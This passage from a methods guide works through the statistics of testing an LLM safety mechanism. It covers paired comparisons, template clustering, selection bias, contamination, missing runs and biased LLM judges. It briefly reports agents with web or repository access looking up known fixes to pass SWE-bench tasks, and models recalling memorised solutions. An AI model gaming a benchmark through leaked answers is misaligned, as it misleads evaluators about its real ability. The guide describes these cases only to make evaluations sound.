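When both systems receive the same requests, their shared difficulty partly cancels out. Let p be the chance that the base model answers a particular request harmfully and q the same chance for the wrapped system. The between-prompt variance of the difference is

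Var(p − q) = Var(p) + Var(q) − 2 Cov(p, q)

The covariance is large if the same requests are dangerous for both systems. The between-prompt variance would be zero only if self-review lowered the chance of a harmful response by the same number of points for every request, so that p − q was constant. A safety mechanism can't do that, because the chance is already zero for requests that the base model always refuses.

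Suppose instead that self-review stops three quarters of the harmful answers to every request, so that q = p/4 and the overall rate falls from 40% to 10%. The effect is 0 on requests that the base model always refuses, 37.5 points on those it answers harmfully half the time, and 75 points on those it always answers harmfully. The formula gives 0.15 + 0.009 − 0.075, or about 0.084. Pairing removes nearly half of the two systems' combined between-prompt variance of 0.159. The rest remains because self-review reduces harmful answers more on some requests than on others.

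The within-prompt variances don't cancel, since each system's runs vary independently. They are 0.09 for the base model and 0.081 for the wrapped system. With 20 requests per system, the standard error of the drop is as follows:

| Design | One run per request | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests for each system | 12.8 points | 8.9 points |
| Same requests for both systems | 11.3 points | 6.5 points |

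Repeated runs therefore help a paired comparison more than a single score. They can cut the standard error of the paired comparison by 42%, compared with 21% for the base model's rate alone.

Comparisons on real benchmarks support this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, once their scores were paired by question, variation between runs usually exceeded variation between questions. On HumanEval, two models scoring near 50% typically have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired test with single runs to detect the difference. Either pairing or averaging many runs reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

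Wang's finding is compatible with that of Zhou and colleagues, who measured the variance of individual scores rather than of differences. Wang also found that temperature mattered on CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, with more variation between runs at 0.8 and more between questions at 0.2. All of the data concern whether answers are correct, so the pattern may differ when testing whether they are harmful.

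New prompts are still better than repeats if they cost the same. In the self-review example, five runs of the 20 shared requests give a standard error of 7.7 points for the drop, while one run of 100 shared requests gives 5.0. Some uncertainty would remain even if the results didn't vary between runs. In one of Wang's examples, one model always answers the same 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another always answers the same 52. Repeating the test would give the same scores every time, but the second model's lead could easily disappear with another 100 questions.

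### Prompts that share a source

All these calculations assume that each prompt is drawn independently from the pool. Test writers often produce several prompts by changing the names or numbers in a template, or take many tasks from one software project. If a system handles one variant of a template badly, it will probably handle the others badly too, so each extra variant adds less information than a new template would.

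The *design effect* measures the loss. If each source supplies m prompts, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in results that lies between sources. At ρ = 0, prompts from one source are no more alike than any others. At ρ = 1, they all give the same result.

Suppose the developer wrote the 20 requests as four variants of each of five templates, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 20 requests provide about as much information as 8 unrelated ones. The standard error of the base model's rate rises from 11.0 to 17.3 points. Related requests also affect the paired comparison. If self-review repaired 6 harmful answers and 4 of them were answers to variants of one template, the p-value of 0.031, which assumes six independent repairs, would be too low.

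Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect using a small maths model's answers to GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems generated from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from.

| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points |
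| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points |

The number of problems is the same in every row, but the score varies more than three times as much with 10 templates as with 100. The usual 95% intervals stayed about the same width throughout, and with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time. At the estimated ρ of 0.74, going from 5 to 10 problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%, so writing more variants would barely have helped.

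Tasks from one software project resemble one another much less. On SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 projects, Qiu estimated ρ at 0.037. Even so, 40 tasks from two randomly chosen projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set.

The simple formula needs a correction when there are few sources, such as templates, to sample from. If a sample includes most of the available templates, its score varies less than the formula assumes. The simple formula predicted that scores from 10 templates would have 2.8 times the standard deviation of scores from 100. The measured ratio was 3.5, because the 100-template samples included much of the pool and their scores were unusually stable. The corrected formula also predicted 3.5.

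Testers can estimate ρ from earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, the published results of ten systems predicted the typical loss of precision for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. Predictions for individual systems were less reliable. If no earlier results exist, Qiu suggests a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. Testers can't always estimate ρ from the test itself, because a sample from one project doesn't show how projects differ.

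### What multilevel models add and assume

A *multilevel model* estimates the overall rate and the different kinds of variation together. It is also called a hierarchical or mixed model. In a simple version for the harmful requests, p is the chance of a harmful answer to request i:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = overall level + effect of request i

The left-hand side is the *log-odds*, a scale that keeps every estimated chance between 0% and 100%. The model treats the request effects as draws from a bell curve whose width it estimates from the data. Further terms can represent the subject, the template or the system.

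Keller and colleagues fitted such models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the estimates of generalized accuracy were close to simple averages but often had narrower intervals. The fitted models also separate variation between runs from variation between questions. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. On the penguin set, answers to the same question were more consistent from run to run, but accuracy varied more from question to question. Extra questions would therefore help more on the penguin set, and extra runs more on the fallacy set.

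*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends Bayesian multilevel models even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Their main advantage is *partial pooling*, which moves the estimate for a small group towards the average of all groups. Suppose the 20 requests cover four subjects with five requests each, and both of the wrapped system's harmful answers concern weapons. The raw rates are 40% for weapons and 0% for the other subjects, but five answers per subject are too few to make either figure believable.

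A simplified form of partial pooling adds imaginary answers to each subject, 10% of them harmful to match the overall rate. With 10 imaginary answers per subject, the estimate for weapons becomes 3/15, or 20%, and the estimate for each other subject becomes 1/15, or 7%. With 2, they are 31% and 3%. A full model estimates from the data how strongly to pool, but four subjects with five answers each provide little evidence about that, so the result depends heavily on the *prior*, the assumption about plausible values that the analyst makes in advance.

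In one example, Luettgau and colleagues compare a model's coding and reasoning scores using a prior under which subjects probably differ very little. Under this prior, the standard deviation between subjects is almost certainly below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 5 percentage points near a rate of 50%. The scores were 47% and 84%, and with 8,025 answers the data easily overrode the prior, though 20 answers probably would not have. The analyst also has to assume a shape for the distributions and that the groups are similar enough for results from one to improve the estimates for others. Luettgau and colleagues reply that these choices are at least explicit, so others can criticise them, and advise checking what results a prior implies before fitting the statistical model. With 20 prompts, the developer should also report how much the result changes under other reasonable priors.

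One of the framework's rules is unsafe for small tests. Under this rule, two systems count as equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. If the base model and the wrapped system each answer 8 of 20 exam questions correctly, analyzing them separately gives identical intervals, so they count as equivalent even though the wrapped system could still be 25 percentage points worse.

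A statistical model cannot recover variation that the test hardly sampled. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) fitted multilevel models to data from agent leaderboards. The leaderboards seldom repeated the same combination of task, language model and scaffold, so the researchers could not separate run-to-run variation from effects specific to one combination. Most of the benchmarks they examined in detail used only two scaffolds, and even unlimited similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

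## Could the choice of test prompts have produced the gain?

The calculations so far treat the 20 requests as a random draw from a large pool. But a developer testing a repair often collects requests that the base model got wrong and checks whether the new version gets them right. This can make a mechanism that does nothing look useful.

### Failures that would have gone away anyway

Give every request its own failure probability p, the chance that the base model answers it harmfully in any one run, and let these probabilities be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The developer runs each request once and keeps the ones that failed. A request enters the kept set with probability p, so risky requests are over-represented in proportion to p. The average failure probability in the kept set is

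∫ p × p dp / ∫ p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. A fresh run of the unchanged model therefore fails on only two thirds of the kept requests. A developer who remembers that the model failed on all of them, and then switches on a useless mechanism, will see failures fall by a third. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Some requests got into the set through bad luck, and the bad luck doesn't repeat.

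Stricter selection reduces the problem only slowly. If the developer keeps only requests that failed k times in k tries, the expected failure rate in the next run is (k + 1)/(k + 2). With three tries, the rate is 4/5, so a useless mechanism appears to remove a fifth of the failures. With ten tries, the rate is 11/12, and the same mechanism appears to remove a twelfth.

The size of the effect depends on the pool. If m is the average failure rate and v is the between-prompt variance, then after one failure

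expected failure rate in a fresh run = m + v/m

If every request always gives the same result, this rate equals 1 and there is no regression. If all requests are equally risky, v is zero and the rate falls to m. The pool used earlier for the harmful requests had m = 0.4 and v = 0.15, so the rate is 77.5%. If the developer had applied an ineffective review only to the 8 requests that failed, and assumed that the other 12 would stay harmless, the count would have fallen from 8 to about 6.2 on average. Rerunning all 20 would have produced no fall on average, because about 1.8 of the 12 would have turned harmful. But regression alone is a poor explanation for a fall to 2, because the chance that no more than 2 of the 8 fail again in this pool is about 0.2%.

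*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard academic questions, shows a similar effect. Its makers tried to filter out questions that existing models could answer, yet models still scored above zero on the rest. The paper attributes this to noise, since a model may guess right in one run and wrong in another. It warns that small score increases near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

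Selecting requests that succeeded has the opposite effect. If failure probabilities across all requests are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a third of the requests that the model handled safely once will fail the next time, so a harmless change would appear to cause failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies prompts with no failures in a few runs and tries to predict which would fail if tested more often.

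### Measuring both arms again

The remedy is to use the first run only to choose prompts, discard its scores and run both arms again. With 60 kept requests and evenly spread probabilities, the expected numbers of harmful answers are as follows.

| What the mechanism does | Base model, selection run | Base model, fresh run | Wrapped system, fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Halves every failure probability | 60 | 40 | 20 |

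When the wrapped system is compared with the selection run, the useless mechanism appears to remove a third of the failures and the useful one two thirds. Comparing it with the fresh runs gives the correct result, which is that the useless mechanism removes none of the failures and the useful one removes half.

Rerunning the old system also removes differences in how testers collected the answers. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, OpenAI took conversations from ordinary ChatGPT use and had the new model rewrite the last answer. It did the same with the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose rewrites had different rates of unacceptable content from its original answers. Part of any gap between the new model's rewrites and the old model's original answers would therefore have come from the procedure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares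 one model's rewrites with another's.

A fresh comparison on selected requests measures a real effect, but that effect may be much larger than the effect on the whole pool. If self-review stops three quarters of the harmful answers to each request in the earlier pool, it prevents 30 harmful answers per 100 requests across the pool, but 58 per 100 among the requests kept after one failure. The developer should therefore also test unselected requests.

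OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on both difficult prompts and a sample of ordinary conversations. OpenAI built the difficult set around cases that its existing models had handled badly, and warns in the card that error rates on this set don't represent normal use. On the sexual-content prompts in that set, 94.4% of GPT-5.5's answers and 94.8% of Sol's were acceptable. In the ordinary conversations, however, the rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with Sol. The results on the difficult prompts gave no sign of this rise, though it may be due to chance, since OpenAI used a lenient significance level of 0.1 and didn't correct for testing many categories.

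### Tests filtered against one model

Many benchmark makers remove the questions that a particular model can already answer, so everyone who later uses the test gets questions selected for that model's failures. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effects of this filtering with 18 models and four language-understanding datasets. They trained simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of each example and removed the examples that those classifiers usually got right.

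Filtering with a strong model made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one dataset where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the models' ranking depended on which model was used as the filter. When Phang and colleagues tested each model on a set filtered with that same model, all but the weakest fell several places in the ranking and none rose. They advise against using the filtering model to measure how difficult the test is.

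Rerunning the filtering model doesn't fix this, because the filter also selects tasks that the model consistently does badly on. Comparing one base model with and without a scaffold avoids this particular bias, since both arms share the model's weaknesses. The comparison is unfair if the baseline is the filtering model and the scaffold is built on a different one. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), for example, started from 599 candidate tasks and kept the ten simulated workplaces that were hardest for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A scaffold built on a later model would have an advantage over those three that didn't come from the scaffold.

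Filtering test prompts can also favour the models used to do the filtering. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a physics dataset that kept only problems GPT-5 could solve, and warns that this may favour GPT-5's model family. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety test, kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused. It compared 15 models from those families with 3 others and attributed the differences to ability rather than the filter, but three outside models are a weak check.

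Removing the test questions that one model can answer from the options alone may leave questions that another model can answer that way. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the four answer options from a Ukrainian examination for judges without the questions. It picked the right option 38.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. After Ovcharov removed the questions it could answer this way, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on them, also without the questions. Ovcharov therefore keeps the model that selects questions separate from the models whose scores he reports.

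### Hard questions and broken ones

A system can also fail a question because the question is faulty, so selecting difficult questions tends to select faulty ones. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters left more examples on which the human annotators had disagreed. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected errors in Humanity's Last Exam, which raised the average accuracy of eight models by 7 to 10 points. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on the questions with a faulty statement or reference answer.

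The best-known case is the audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). OpenAI had helped create the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove bad tasks, and by 2026 improvement in the leading scores had slowed at around 80%. To find out what caused the remaining failures, OpenAI selected the 138 of 500 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one.

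They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one task's tests import a function, `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them, so it doesn't estimate the rate for the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The other 362 may include more faulty tasks, but faults that make a task nearly impossible should be rare among tasks that o3 solved reliably.

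A developer who tests a new scaffold on the tasks that a base model still fails will therefore use a set full of faulty tasks. On these tasks, guessing the missing details or having seen them before helps much more than better programming. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it.

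### When prior exposure cancels out

Such a model was probably trained on the material, a problem known as *contamination*. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) lists several ways this can happen. Developers train on web pages that include published tests, or on public material that somebody later made into a test. Companies may also store the questions that testers send to their models and train on those.

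To look for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each SWE-bench task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details for some tasks. Gemini did so from little more than a task's identification number. This is strong evidence of exposure, but OpenAI does not report how many points it added to any model's score. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect directly by training models on web text mixed with copies of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and found that scores rose with contamination.

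OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, now marks the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Contamination is most damaging in a comparison of different base models, because one may have seen more of the test than another. When both arms use the same base model, they start with the same memories, and the effect depends on what the mechanism does with them. Let c be the share of tasks that both arms solve from memory, and let b and w be the scores of the base model and the wrapped system on the rest. Then

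measured gain = [c + (1 − c)w] − [c + (1 − c)b] = (1 − c)(w − b)

The memorised tasks add equally to both scores, so they shrink the measured gain. If c is 40% and the mechanism adds 10 points on unfamiliar tasks, the test shows a gain of 6 points. Contamination of this kind can hide a gain but can't create one. A safety test may also hide a gain if training already taught the base model to refuse the test requests, because self-review then has few failures to correct.

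The bias can instead inflate the measured gain when the mechanism helps the model recall answers it has already seen. For example, a model that has seen 40 of 100 test tasks might recall half of those 40 fixes on its own. A scaffold that first prompts it to describe what later versions of the software changed might raise this to three quarters, which would add 10 points to the test score with no benefit on new tasks.

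Tools can have the same effect even when the training data isn't contaminated. Epoch AI warns that an agent with web access may find the original dataset online. On SWE-bench, some repositories contained their later history, where an agent could look up the fix. NIST notes that outsiders could assess how much this loophole had affected the leaderboard because the benchmark's maintainers had published the agents' transcripts. A base model without web access or a command line can't use either leak, so all of the benefit would be counted as a gain from the scaffold.

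### The best of ten versions

A developer can also choose among mechanisms. Suppose ten versions of the review question have no effect, so that each wrapped system has a true rate of 60% harmless answers. If each version is tested on its own 20 requests, the best of the ten will score about 76% on average, which means fewer than 5 harmful answers instead of the expected 8. The chance that a single ineffective version leaves 2 or fewer harmful answers is 0.4%, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 3.5%.

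With 100 requests per version, the best score exceeds the true score by 7 or 8 points instead of 16. Giving all ten versions the same 20 requests would also reduce the excess, to about 10 points in the earlier pool. The winner still needs a new test, as did the winner of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's simulated search among useless designs.

A developer may also produce an apparent gain by choosing which benchmark to report. If a developer tests a mechanism that has no effect on ten independent benchmarks, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level. Reporting only the most favourable subject within a single benchmark creates the same problem.

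Leaving out questions after seeing results is sometimes reasonable. *FUSE* (2026) tests a way of choosing the best of 50 answers on 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, after dropping questions for which no answer was correct. No method could have chosen a correct answer to those, so the exclusion doesn't favour FUSE over its rivals, but it does enlarge every score and difference. FUSE scored 54.3%, against 52.1% for a single answer. If the dropped questions had made up half of the test, the 2.2-point lead would have been 1.1 points on the full test.

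A developer who checks the results after each batch of prompts and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 is more likely to get a false alarm. With equal batches, five checks raise the rate of false alarms from 5% to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. This is hard to detect in a finished paper because papers give the final number of prompts but seldom the number of checks. Fixing the number of prompts in advance prevents the problem.

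People who know how a mechanism works can end up writing prompts that suit it, even if nobody has seen a score. Someone who wrote a review question about whether an answer would "help someone cause harm" will readily think of openly dangerous requests, which the question catches easily. They may not think of requests that split a dangerous task into innocent-looking steps. Fresh runs and large samples don't fix this, so somebody who doesn't know how the mechanism works should write the requests or draw them from real use. People who know the prompts can likewise end up building a mechanism that suits them, which probably explains why the hand-built ARC-AGI-3 scaffold failed on an unfamiliar game.

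### Runs that go missing

Crashes, time limits and content filters remove runs from a test, and how the missing runs are counted can decide the result. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of questions hidden in stories, a filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through, but its score drops to about 2% if the blocked attempts count as failures. The paper labels the low figure a lower bound and doesn't use it to rank the model.

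Even a few missing tasks matter when the claimed gain is small. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of technical difficulties. If a system solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

Rerunning a failed call doesn't bias the result if the failure had nothing to do with the prompt. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (October 2026), 137 calls failed because of a sign-in error before any model had replied, and the researchers repeated them. Rerunning a scaffold after a timeout can bias the result, because difficult prompts cause more timeouts. A self-review step adds calls and so adds chances to crash. If 3 of the wrapped system's 20 runs had crashed and the developer had counted them as harmless, the true number of harmful answers could be as many as 5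 instead of 2. The developer should report the crashes in each arm and recalculate the result twice, counting the missing runs first as harmless and then as harmful.

### What to hold out

A *held-out set* consists of test prompts that nobody used while building or tuning the system. What the developer needs to hold out depends on how broad the claim is. Kapoor and colleagues recommend the same principle for agent benchmarks.

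| Claim about self-review | What to keep out of development |
|---|---|
| It works on further requests of the same kinds | Individual requests, with all variants of one template kept together |
| It works on other kinds of harmful request | Whole kinds, such as every request about fraud |
| It works in other fields of use | Whole domains, such as medical advice if development used only general chat |

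The engineering study shows the difference between the top two rows. Its researchers kept a family of problems only if models failed on at least two of three trial problems and the errors met a further condition on size. They then generated new problems from those families and ran both arms at the same time. Using new problems removes the luck of the first selection, but the researchers had still chosen the families for their difficulty, so *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* limits its results to those families.

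A held-out set loses some of its value each time the developer checks the score and changes the system in response, because the system is gradually tuned to that set. Epoch AI raises the same concern about adjusting a harness separately for each model. Hiding the prompts from the scaffold's developer is also not enough if they were in the base model's training data.

An outside body can keep the test prompts itself. In July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation programme that uses datasets model developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme begins with models that handle images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. But outsiders can't check secret prompts for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified. As a compromise, NIST's guidance on agent tests suggests publishing data on a representative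 subset of tasks and holding back the rest.

### Are the hard cases the ones that matter?

Developers have good reason to test a safety mechanism on difficult prompts. Random sampling mostly finds requests that the base model already handles well, and these do not need a safety mechanism. OpenAI estimated a rate of 0.05% for disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.5. At that rate, a tester would have to read about 2,000 ordinary answers to find one example. Collecting known failures takes far less work and focuses the test on the harm that the mechanism is supposed to prevent.

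Selecting prompts on these grounds is legitimate if the developer measures both arms again and limits the claim to requests of the selected kind. OpenAI limits one of its claims about GPT-6 Astra this way, saying the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to "challenging requests" from real use and from people who tried to provoke harmful answers. That is useful to know, but it isn't an estimate of how much harm ordinary users will encounter.

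The defence doesn't justify leaving out the easy requests altogether. A test set containing only requests that the base model reliably fails can't show whether the mechanism spoils answers that were good without it. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) adds that keeping only the items one model fails can remove whole skills from a test, because that model has already mastered them.

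With a sample of each kind, the developer can also recover the overall effect:

overall effect = share selected × effect on selected + share not selected × effect on the rest

In the earlier pool, one run selects 40% of requests. Self-review prevents 58 harmful answers per 100 on those requests and about 11 per 100 on the other 60%. The weighted average is 30 per 100, which is the effect on the whole pool.

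## Could the scoring have produced the gain?

Even with well-chosen prompts and fresh runs, the gain could come from how harmful answers are counted. In the running example, a judge counted 8 and then 2. A judge that misses harmful answers and raises false alarms at the same rates in both arms can't create a difference that isn't there. But if it misses a larger share of the harmful answers from the wrapped system, the count falls even when the answers are just as harmful.

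Two figures describe the judge's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers that it marks as harmful, and *specificity* is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmless. If p is the true rate of harmful answers, then on average

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the harmful answers that the judge catches and the second is its false alarms.

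Suppose 40% of answers are harmful in both arms, and self-review only makes answers open with cautious phrases. The judge never flags a harmless answer. It catches 95% of the base model's harmful answers but only 60% of the wrapped system's, because the cautious openings mislead it. The observed rates are 0.4 × 0.95 = 38% and 0.4 × 0.60 = 24%, an apparent gain of 14 points even though self-review did not reduce harmful answers. A larger sample would make this false gain look more convincing. With 1,000 requests per arm, the counts would be about 380 and 240, and the difference would be significant under any standard test.

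Errors of this size would explain only a small part of the drop from 8 to 2. With the same two sensitivities, observed rates of 40% and 10% correspond to true rates of about 42% and 17%, so the true drop would be 25 points instead of 30. Judge errors would explain the whole drop only if the judge caught just 24% of the wrapped system's harmful answers.

If the judge's error rates are the same in both arms, the formula gives

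observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. If those rates are the same for both systems, the measured gain is 0.6 times the real one, so a gain of 10 points looks like 6. Such errors therefore understate gains, as memorised test questions do.

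Unequal errors are likely in a common set-up where the same model carries out the self-review and acts as the judge, with the same question about harm in both steps. Suppose the review catches 30 of 40 harmful drafts and the scaffold refuses those requests. The model did not flag the other 10 as harmful, so as the judge it will probably miss most of them again and report a rate near zero. A different model with a different question is less likely to miss the same drafts.

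### What sways a judge?

The 60% in the example is invented, but cautious phrases do mislead judge models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, collected 4,606 answers to 576 prompts on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. They showed 11 judge models each answer next to a copy that was identical except for an opening apology, and asked which was safer. The correct verdict was always a tie, but nine judges chose the apologetic copy more often than the original. For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between the two shares was 97 percentage points. Command R Plus was almost neutral, and Command R chose the original more often.

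The effect was smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models, with the apology added to one model's answers moving its win rate by at most 15 points. All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier. They compared pairs of answers, so the results don't show how often a judge would miss harm when answering yes or no about a single answer.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges that agreed more with human raters were not necessarily better at ignoring apologies. If most of the safe answers in a human-labelled set begin with an apology, a judge can match the human labels by favouring apologies. High agreement with human raters on someone else's data is therefore weak evidence that a judge can fairly compare two arms that differ in tone.

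Newer language-model judges seem to have fewer of these problems. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave the same bias tests to two language-model judges from 2024, five from 2026, and eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. To separate bias from randomness, they sent each original prompt twice and counted only the verdict changes beyond those that repetition caused. The 2026 language models hardly changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. The typed decision models were more biased, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. But they are 37 times cheaper than the 2026 language models, so developers may well choose them for large tests.

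Length has no consistent effect on judges' preferences. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality with two versions of each comparison. In one, the longer answer adds only padding, and in the other, the shorter answer is missing some content. On a scale where 0 means no preference, three judges favoured padding, with scores from 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude slightly disfavoured it, at −0.12. All of them usually judged the truncated answer to be worse. In the safety comparisons by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, wordier versions with the same meaning moved win rates by less than 2.5 points. A developer whose scaffold lengthens answers therefore has to test how their own judge responds to length.

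Judges also tend to favour models from their own family. This bias is hard to measure because those models' answers may simply be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models judge answers from all four families to 194 prompts, for 9,312 judgments in all. They compared the support each family's answers received from its own judge with the support the same answers received from the other three. Answers from Qwen, the strongest family, got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Yi, the weakest, got 49.7% and 42.1%. Every family got more support from its own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and by 6.7 on average. A simpler calculation, which compared a judge's support for its own family with its support for rivals, had made Qwen look very biased and Yi unbiased.

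*Play Favorites* (2025), which also controls for quality, reports that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B rated its own too low. Most of this bias should cancel when one base model is compared with and without a scaffold, because both sets of answers come from the same model family. The bias matters when the two systems use different base models. It may also matter when a second model rewrites the scaffolded system's answers, since Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave more support to text they could predict more easily. If the rewriting model is related to the judge, only the scaffolded system's answers become more predictable to the judge.

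### Blinding and its limits

The first remedy is to *blind* the judge, so that it isn't told which arm an answer came from. The developer removes system names and other labels, mixes answers from both arms in random order, and uses the same instructions for all. If the judge compares answers in pairs, it should see each pair in both orders. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, which used models older than those of 2026, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the order changed.

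Blinding a judge to the models' names can't hide the style of their answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge in a test of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Revealing the models' names reduced this bias by about 8%, so most of it must come from the answers themselves.

To test for the suspected effect, the developer can put the wrapped system's cautious opening in front of each of the 8 base model answers that the judge marked as harmful, then have the judge score them again. The harmful content is unchanged, so the judge should still mark all 8 as harmful. If it marks only 5, the opening alone can make this judge miss harmful answers. Scoring the original 8 a second time would show how many verdicts change by chance.

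### Checking a sample from each arm

People also need to read some of the answers, including ones the judge passed. In the worked case, 100 answers from each arm would divide as follows.

| | Judge says harmful | Judge says harmless | Harmful answers among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38 | 62 | 2 (3%) |
| Wrapped system | 24 | 76 | 16 (21%) |

All of the judge's errors are in the second column, so a developer who checked only the flagged answers would find every verdict correct and conclude that the judge was excellent. Reading 30 passed answers from each arm would turn up about one harmful answer from the base model and six from the wrapped system. Adding the missed answers gives the wrapped system's true rate, 24% + 0.21 × 76% = 40%.

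The readers should not know which arm an answer came from, what the judge decided, or which result the developer hopes for. More than one person should read each answer, because people also disagree about quality and harm. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two trained readers agreed on 266 of 400 comparisons.

With enough answers that people have labelled, the developer can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and reverse the formula:

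true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction dates from 1978, and Lee and colleagues adapt it to language-model judges. In the worked case, it gives 0.38/0.95 and 0.24/0.60. Both equal 40%, so the false gain disappears.

The developer has to estimate the judge's errors separately for each arm. If the developer pooled the labelled answers and used the average sensitivity of 77.5% for both arms, the corrected rates would be 49% and 31%. This correction would increase the false gain from 14 points to 18 and make the result look more trustworthy.

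Estimating the judge's sensitivity also adds uncertainty. Suppose the judge has scored 1,000 answers from the wrapped system, and it caught 30 of the 50 harmful answers in a separate sample labelled by people. The corrected rate is 40%, with a standard error of about 5 points. If the sensitivity were known exactly, the standard error would be about 2 points. Scoring more answers with the judge barely helps at this stage, so the developer needs more human labels. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, for example 10 harmful and 10 harmless answers, and then labelling more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

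The correction is almost useless in a 20-request test. If the wrapped system gave 8 harmful answers and the judge caught 5, the exact interval for the judge's sensitivity runs from 24% to 91%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from 27% to 100%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates become unstable when the labelled set is small, and that no correction fully makes up for a poor judge. But the two arms have only 40 answers in total, so people can read them all in an afternoon and no correction is needed.

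### An agent that does nothing

Code that scores answers makes mistakes too. An easy way to find some of them is to run a *do-nothing baseline*, an agent that returns an empty answer to every task. It should score near zero on a test of ability.

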